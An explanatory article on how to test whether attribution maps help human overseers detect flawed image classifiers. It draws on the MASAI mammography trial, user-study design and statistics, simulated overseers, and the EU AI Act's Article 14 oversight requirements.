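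A reader study could not have produced these results. Researchers running a reader study select cases in which they already know who has cancer, whereas the MASAI team followed women whose cancers everyone might have missed. The radiologists' decisions in MASAI also affected real patients, among whom cancer was as common as usual. The main weakness of the American comparisons was that the women in one group might have been easier to diagnose, and random assignment made this unlikely in MASAI.

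However, the trial had no group in which radiologists saw the risk scores without the marks, so it can't show how much the marks contributed. The results also come from one country, with one company's AI and a low recall rate. Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University, while England is running its own test first. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the English trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

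### How far the comparison with attribution maps goes

CAD marks and attribution maps both highlight parts of an image for a person to judge. The highlights can be accurate without improving the person's decisions, and most of them may be unrelated to the problem the person is looking for. Radiologists see many CAD marks on healthy tissue, and an overseer who checks mostly sound models will likewise see many odd-looking highlights that don't indicate a flaw.

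A CAD mark shows where disease may be, while an attribution map shows which parts of the image influenced the model's output. A CAD mark on a tumour is correct and supports the right decision. An attribution map can be accurate about the model and still give a radiologist no reason to overrule a wrong diagnosis, as Gandomkar and colleagues' results on benign lung scans suggested. Checking an attribution map also takes an experiment on the model, whereas a biopsy can show whether a CAD mark was right.

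Overseers who judge whole models also have an advantage over radiologists who use CAD. A radiologist must decide about each woman separately, but an overseer can look at many maps from one model before deciding. Highlights on the same hospital tag across many images are much stronger evidence of a flaw than a single odd map. The figure of thousands of false marks per extra cancer therefore doesn't apply to judging whole models.

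An overseer's mistakes may take longer to discover than a mammogram reader's. Many missed cancers cause symptoms within a few years, but a model that relies on a hospital tag may appear to work well until someone uses it at another hospital.

MASAI's success is also not evidence that attribution maps work. The AI gave radiologists additional evidence about whether a woman had cancer, while an overseer needs evidence about whether the AI is wrong. The radiologists often disagreed with the AI. They recalled only 38.9% of the women whose examinations it put in the highest risk category, although they were told to recall all of them except obvious false positives. The published results do not show whether the AI's marks helped them decide when to overrule it.

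## What a study must show before a map counts as an oversight tool

The table scores eight user studies on the features that a convincing test of attribution maps needs. Participants judged or described whole models in the first five studies and dealt with single outputs in the last three.

| Study | Sound models or correct outputs included | No-map control | Placebo map | Blinded participants | Number judged | d′ or ROC reported | Realistic prevalence | Real overseers |
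|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues (huskies) | No | Before and after | No | Yes | 1 model | No | No | Partly |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | No | No | Yes | 4 models | No | No | Partly |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | One group | At least 2 models | No | No | Partly |
| Colin and colleagues | Not compared | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 models | No | No | No |
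| Sixt and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Partly | 1 model | No | No | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | 450 outputs per task | No | No | No |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 6 outputs per person | No | No | Yes |
| Jin and colleagues | Yes | Before and after | No | – | 25 outputs | No | Yes | Yes |

"Before and after" means the same people answered first without maps and then with them. A dash means the researchers planted no flaw, so there was nothing to hide from participants. "Partly" in the last column means some or all participants knew machine learning but were not responsible for a real model. Sixt and colleagues tested counterfactuals and concepts instead of ordinary attribution maps, but they designed their study as a template for others.

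Most of these features appear in at least one study. Two studies used placebo maps and two others used real overseers, but none used both. None of the first five studies asked people to judge more than a handful of models, a weakness that recruiting more participants would do the least to fix.

### Models are the cases

When overseers judge whole models, each model is one case, as each patient is in a radiology study. Suppose 200 radiologists read one scan with cancer and one healthy scan, with and without a detection aid. Even if the aid helped nearly all of them, the result wouldn't show that it helps radiologists find cancer in general, because it might just work well on that tumour. An experiment in which 200 people judge one flawed and one sound dog classifier has the same problem, because the flawed model's shortcut may happen to be easy to see, or the sound model's maps may happen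 to look tidy.

Radiology's variance formula shows how much this matters. The illustrative values used here are σ²R = 0.002 for variation between people in how much the maps help them, σ²C = 0.04 for variation between models, and σ²E = 0.2 for everything else. Both designs below collect 400 judgements with maps and 400 without.

| | 200 people, 2 models | 20 people, 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| People: σ²R/R | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
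| Models: σ²C/C | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Everything else: σ²E/RC | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Standard error of the difference in AUC | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The standard error is the square root of twice the sum of the three rows above it. The first design has ten times as many people but nearly three times the standard error. Adding more people would barely reduce the error, because almost all of it comes from the term for models.

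The researchers might not notice how uncertain their result is, because with only one flawed and one sound model they cannot estimate how much the maps' effect varies between models. Their analysis would probably omit this variation and give a standard error of 0.03. A gain of 0.10 in AUC would then look highly significant, although it is only half the true standard error.

Even 20 models are too few to detect a modest benefit. With that many, the standard error is 0.07, so a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the gain is about 0.20 or larger. Detecting a gain of 0.10 would take about 80 models, but each person could judge just a few of them. If 300 people each judged eight different models, four with maps and four without, the standard error would be roughly 0.037. These figures rest on invented variances, so researchers should estimate the real ones in a pilot study.

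If a study retrained one network from 80 random starting points and every flawed copy relied on the same hospital tag, it would show only whether maps reveal that tag. Similarly, when a study's cases are single outputs from one classifier, its conclusion covers only that classifier.

### Building the flawed and sound models

Researchers first train models with planted flaws and comparable models without them. They then have to confirm what each model relies on, because a model may not use a planted shortcut.

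The usual way to check whether a model relies on a feature is to change that feature in an image and record how the output changes. The direction of the change matters as well as its size. In Sixt and colleagues' test with abstract animals, changing the background shifted the model's score by a median of 0.52, nearly as much as changing the block shape (0.58). But the score rose or fell at random when the background changed. A researcher who looked only at the size of the change could have mistaken an irrelevant feature for a shortcut.

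Flawed and sound models should be about equally accurate on the images participants see. Otherwise people can pick out the flawed ones by counting wrong predictions, as they did with the dog classifier trained on random labels.

Researchers can only establish that a "sound" model is free of the flaws they tested for. If several participants flag a sound model and name the same feature, they may have found a flaw that nobody planted. The researchers should specify in the study plan how they will check such reports and whether a confirmed flaw changes the scoring.

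The planted flaws should also differ in kind. Maps showed pasted tags much better than blurred backgrounds, so a test set with only tags would overstate how useful the maps are, while one with only blur would make them look useless. A reasonable mix would include small objects, large regions, image quality and relations between parts of an image. Nobody knows how common each kind is in practice, so researchers should report results for each kind as well as the average. For some models, they should also show participants only images without the shortcut, since a real overseer may never see an image that contains it.

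### Keeping participants blind

Researchers should not tell participants which flaws to expect, or have them choose from a short list that includes those flaws. Keeping participants blind is hard when each person judges several models, because someone who finds that one model relies on a hospital tag will look for tags in the next. Each person should therefore see each kind of flaw only once. Reporting people's results on their first model separately would also help.

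Participants still need to learn how to read the maps. Sixt and colleagues handled this well by showing participants three short videos, each followed by a quiz. The videos showed idealised explanations of biases that did not occur in the experiment, so participants could learn to read the maps without finding out which biases the experiment contained.

Their exclusions are more worrying. After the main study, they removed people whose written answers were copied or suggested a serious misunderstanding. This removed 9 of the 80 people who used the image grid, 18 of the 80 who used counterfactuals and 21 of the 80 who used concepts. A confusing explanation can produce confused answers, so this rule may remove the people who were confused by the explanation. It can hardly have changed the conclusion about concepts, which did far worse than the grid anyway, but it could matter when results are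 closer. Researchers can avoid the problem by excluding people only for failures that happen before they see any maps, and by also reporting results for everyone.

### Four comparisons

A difference between two groups answers a different question depending on what the second group saw.

| The comparison group sees | What a better result with maps would mean |
|---|---|
| Inputs and predictions alone | The maps add something |
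| Predictions and a placebo map | The content of the maps matters, not just their presence |
| A grid of images sorted by the model's output | The maps are better than a display that anyone can make without special methods |
| Predictions and the model's confidence | The maps are better than a number that the model already provides |

Including a placebo can change a study's conclusion. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Word highlights made with LIME raised accuracy by an estimated 10 percentage points compared with no explanation (95% confidence interval 7 to 13). Highlights on random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Without the random highlights, the whole 10 points would have looked like a benefit of LIME's explanations. Participants were judging reviews, not looking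 for flaws in an AI, so the effect might be larger or smaller in oversight.

A placebo map should look like the real attribution map. For Grad-CAM, researchers could show a coarse map of the same image computed from an unrelated network. People might ignore a placebo with an obviously different style, which would make the real map look better than it is.

The image grid is a strong baseline because people have found real biases by looking at a model's outputs. Sixt and colleagues mention Twitter's image-cropping algorithm, which users discovered favoured white people over people of colour. For a fair comparison, every group should see the same number of images (50 in their study).

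Confidence matters most for single outputs, where it predicted a chest X-ray model's errors better than attribution maps did. For whole models, the sorted grid already uses confidence.

### What to ask and what to decide beforehand

For each model, participants should rate how likely it is that the model relies on something it should not, then name that feature in their own words, and finally say whether they would approve the model. The ratings give an ROC curve. The approval question comes last so that tolerance of a known bias does not affect the measure of detection.

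A study should also report a false-alarm rate for the features participants name, which is how often they name a feature the model does not rely on. If 40% of participants name the background for models that rely on it, but 30% also name it for sound models, most of the correct answers may be guesses. The people who code the written answers should not know which model or display each answer refers to. Coding also involves judgment. When two annotators for Sixt and colleagues independently decided which participants had understood the task, their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

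Before collecting data, the researchers should set the smallest gain that would make the maps worth using. Suppose a hospital group reviews 100 models a year, of which ten are flawed. If maps raised the hit rate by 10 percentage points without adding false alarms, reviewers would catch one more flawed model a year. If the maps added two hours of work per model, that catch would take 200 extra hours. The group can decide whether one more catch is worth that time without seeing any results.

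If the hit rate was 0.50 and the false-alarm rate 0.20 before, this improvement raises AUC by only about 0.06. With the variances used above, a study would need about 200 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even with unlimited participants. A useful gain can therefore be too small for an affordable study to confirm.

The maps are useful enough if the whole confidence interval lies above the minimum, and not useful enough if the whole interval lies below it. A result whose interval contains the minimum is inconclusive. The biased-model result of Jabbour and colleagues, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2 points, would be inconclusive for any minimum between those values.

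Researchers should also register the analysis in advance. The analysis should treat both people and models as samples from larger groups, so that the confidence interval covers new overseers and new models. Registration helps readers tell planned results from chance findings. Sixt and colleagues registered their two main comparisons, but not the comparison of individual attributes in which counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias. They corrected for the number of tests, but the finding is still better treated as a lead to follow up.

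### Rare flaws and real work

A study with equal numbers of flawed and sound models gives the most precise ROC curve for a given number of models, but people tend to flag less readily when flaws are rare. Researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with a smaller share of flawed models.

To match a prevalence of 2%, a study would need 980 sound models for every 20 flawed ones. A prevalence of 10% is more practical. If 100 people each judged 20 models, two of them flawed, the study would have 200 judgements of flawed models and 1,800 of sound ones. That should be enough to see a large shift in the criterion, though not to measure what happens at 2%. Prevalence is easier to match when people judge single outputs, because researchers can use a model's natural error rate.

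The last stage is a trial in a real workplace. An organisation could randomly assign its review teams to work with or without maps, and slip models with planted flaws into their normal workload. It would need a reliable way to withdraw those models before anyone used them. The main outcomes would be how many flawed models the teams approved, how many sound ones they rejected and how long they took. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report on a 2025 research seminar, also suggests measuring overseers' mental workload, the time it takes to resolve a problem, and the AI system's performance with and without oversight.

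Such a trial can fail for reasons unrelated to the maps. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. A map can help only with knowledge of the situation. If managers ignore reviewers' objections, flawed models will go into use however clearly the maps show the problem. The trial should therefore record what reviewers detected separately from what the organisation did about it.

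Developers could make a stronger claim after each stage.

| Evidence | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| Maps from certified flawed and sound models, without participants | The maps differ when a model has one of these flaws |
| Better detection than with predictions alone, by blinded people | Showing maps helps people like these find flaws in these models |
| Better detection than with a placebo | The information in the maps causes the improvement |
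| Better detection than with an image grid or confidence | Maps are a better choice than these simpler aids |
| The same result across many models and kinds of flaw | Maps should also help with new models that have similar flaws |
| A gain that persists when flaws are rare | Maps help at a realistic level of suspicion |
| Fewer flawed models approved in a workplace trial | Maps improve oversight in workplaces like this one |

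### Cost and artificial flaws

User studies with lay participants are fairly cheap, which weakens the objection that nobody will pay for them. Sixt and colleagues spent about £5,000 in total, including pilots and software, and estimated that testing one new explanation against their image grid would cost about £1,400.

The design with 80 models and 300 people would cost more, but not prohibitively so. If each judgement took ten minutes, participants would work 400 hours in total. At £11.45 an hour, the average that Sixt and colleagues paid, that comes to about £4,600. Professionals at £100 an hour would cost £40,000, but a smaller number would be enough. With 100 professionals, the total would fall to about £13,000 and the standard error would rise only from about 0.037 to 0.045, though recruiting them may be harder than paying them.

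Training the models is an additional expense, and its size depends on the task. Cardozo and colleagues trained 200 models for each shortcut, though on simple computer-generated shapes. A developer could stop once the maps failed a stage, and would not have to repeat the whole protocol for every hospital that used the same kind of map for a similar task.

A more serious objection is that planted flaws are artificial. A pasted tag may be easier to notice than the shortcuts models learn by themselves, or harder to take seriously. Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that does poorly on their abstract animals would probably also do poorly on natural images whose features overlap in the same way. That is plausible, but a method that works on simple artificial animals may still fail on X-rays, where an overseer has much more to look at.

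Researchers could add models with shortcuts that arose naturally, such as the COVID-19 classifiers that relied on markers at the edge of an X-ray. But attribution maps were part of the investigation that found that flaw, and a collection of flaws discovered with maps would overstate how well maps reveal flaws in general. Planted flaws avoid this bias because the researchers choose them before computing any maps.

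### Simulated overseers

Software could act as a simulated overseer and screen maps before any people take part. Cardozo and colleagues trained a second classifier to recognise flawed models from their maps, while Guo and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-14B. They trained one text classifier on data that included toxic comments and another on data that did not, then had Qwen3-14B judge whether a classifier had seen toxic comments. The explanations it received listed the one to five most important features inside the classifier.

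One or two features made no difference to the language model's accuracy, while five raised it by about 4 percentage points. Yet according to the researchers' calculations, three features already contained nearly all the useful information. They conclude that the decision-maker was not using all the information it had, and that training might help.

It is unclear whether people would also have failed to use this information, because a language model may read a list of features quite differently. The experiment also compared only two classifiers, one with the bias and one without it, so peculiarities of those two could have affected the result, however many texts the language model saw.

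Simulation is better at ruling maps out than at approving them. If software trained on many labelled maps can't separate flawed models from sound ones, people are unlikely to do so by eye, although they may have knowledge that the software lacks, such as that a hospital tag has nothing to do with disease. Even if the software succeeds, people may fail, because the software can use patterns too faint for them to see.

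### Calculating the possible benefit first

Guo and colleagues propose another step before testing people, which is to calculate how much any explanation could improve a decision. They describe a decision by its possible states s (the model is flawed or sound), the available actions a (approve or reject), the utility u(a, s) of each combination, and the probability of each state. They then imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows all the relevant probabilities. Two quantities matter:

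R₀ = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

R_X = E_x[maxₐ E[u(a, s) | x]]

R₀ is the best average result achievable without looking at individual cases, and R_X is the best achievable after seeing the information x about each case. The difference, R_X − R₀, is the most the information could improve the average result for someone who would otherwise always take whichever single action is best on average.

Suppose that 2% of models are flawed, that approving a flawed model causes a loss of 50 units, and that rejecting a sound one causes a loss of 1. The average loss per model is 1.00 if overseers approve everything and 0.98 if they reject everything, so even perfect information could reduce the loss by only 0.98 compared with rejecting everything. If overseers without maps have a hit rate of 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, their average loss is 0.70, so maps could reduce it by at most 0.70.

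If maps only made these people more suspicious, raising their hit rate to 0.70 and their false-alarm rate to 0.38, the average loss per model would fall to 0.67. If maps raised the hit rate to 0.70 without adding false alarms, it would fall to 0.50. If the two errors were equally bad, approving every model would give an average loss of 0.02, so no aid could improve on it much.

Guo and colleagues apply the method to decisions about whether a patient should have a biopsy, using hospital records and chest X-rays. Information about individual patients could improve the average result by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the result without it. Explanations alone contained much less of this information, though those that showed a similar patient contained more than LIME or SHAP. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers had to group the images and explanations into clusters to make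 the calculation possible, and they inferred the doctors' decisions from written reports.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on product reviews and found that explanations added little that people's own judgements did not already reflect. The explanations' effects on accuracy were correspondingly small, ranging from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 1. They say the calculation would have predicted this. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for the method because the results were already known.

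They also prove that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Any benefit must come from helping imperfect people use information they already had. This applies to an overseer who checks the outputs of one fixed model, but not in the same way to one who must find out whether a model is flawed. An attribution map depends on the model's parameters as well as on the image, so it can reveal something about the model that the image and the output do not.

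The calculation can save money by identifying tasks where no map could help much. It can't replace the experiment, because overseers may not benefit from a map even when it could help them a lot.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly and decide not to use them. The article mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" as an aid to correct interpretation. An attribution map could be such a tool, but these provisions set no minimum for how much it must help.

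The requirement does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules on high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The EU postponed the original dates in 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states that the late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

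The law presumes that a system that conforms to these standards meets the corresponding legal requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A developer therefore cannot yet look up what evidence would show that overseers can detect a flawed model.

In their paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check whether human oversight works. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Or researchers could have overseers monitor a system for a set time and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. Researchers could also compare different kinds of explanation in a controlled experiment. Checklists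 take few resources but may certify oversight that doesn't work. Experiments measure overseers' performance directly, but they need specialists, and the results may not hold in another setting or after a system update.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. For attribution maps, this rule could miss the problem, because auditors could easily tick "The overseer has an interpretation tool" and get a clear result even if the maps were useless. It would be safer to require experimental evidence for each type of tool and task before the tool could satisfy a checklist item. Auditors could then check locally that overseers had the right training, enough time and the authority to act.

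*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for documenting oversight, including who monitors the system, what information they receive, how they decide and how they can intervene. The researchers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two overseers with overlapping duties might each leave a problem to the other.

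The template does not test whether people detect flaws, and Gaube and colleagues say that compliance criteria are still hard to put into practice. But they identify three preconditions for monitoring: overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. These closely match the first three premises of the case for attribution maps. An auditor who found "attribution map" in a completed template could ask for evidence on each precondition, and then for the comparison with overseers who had no map.
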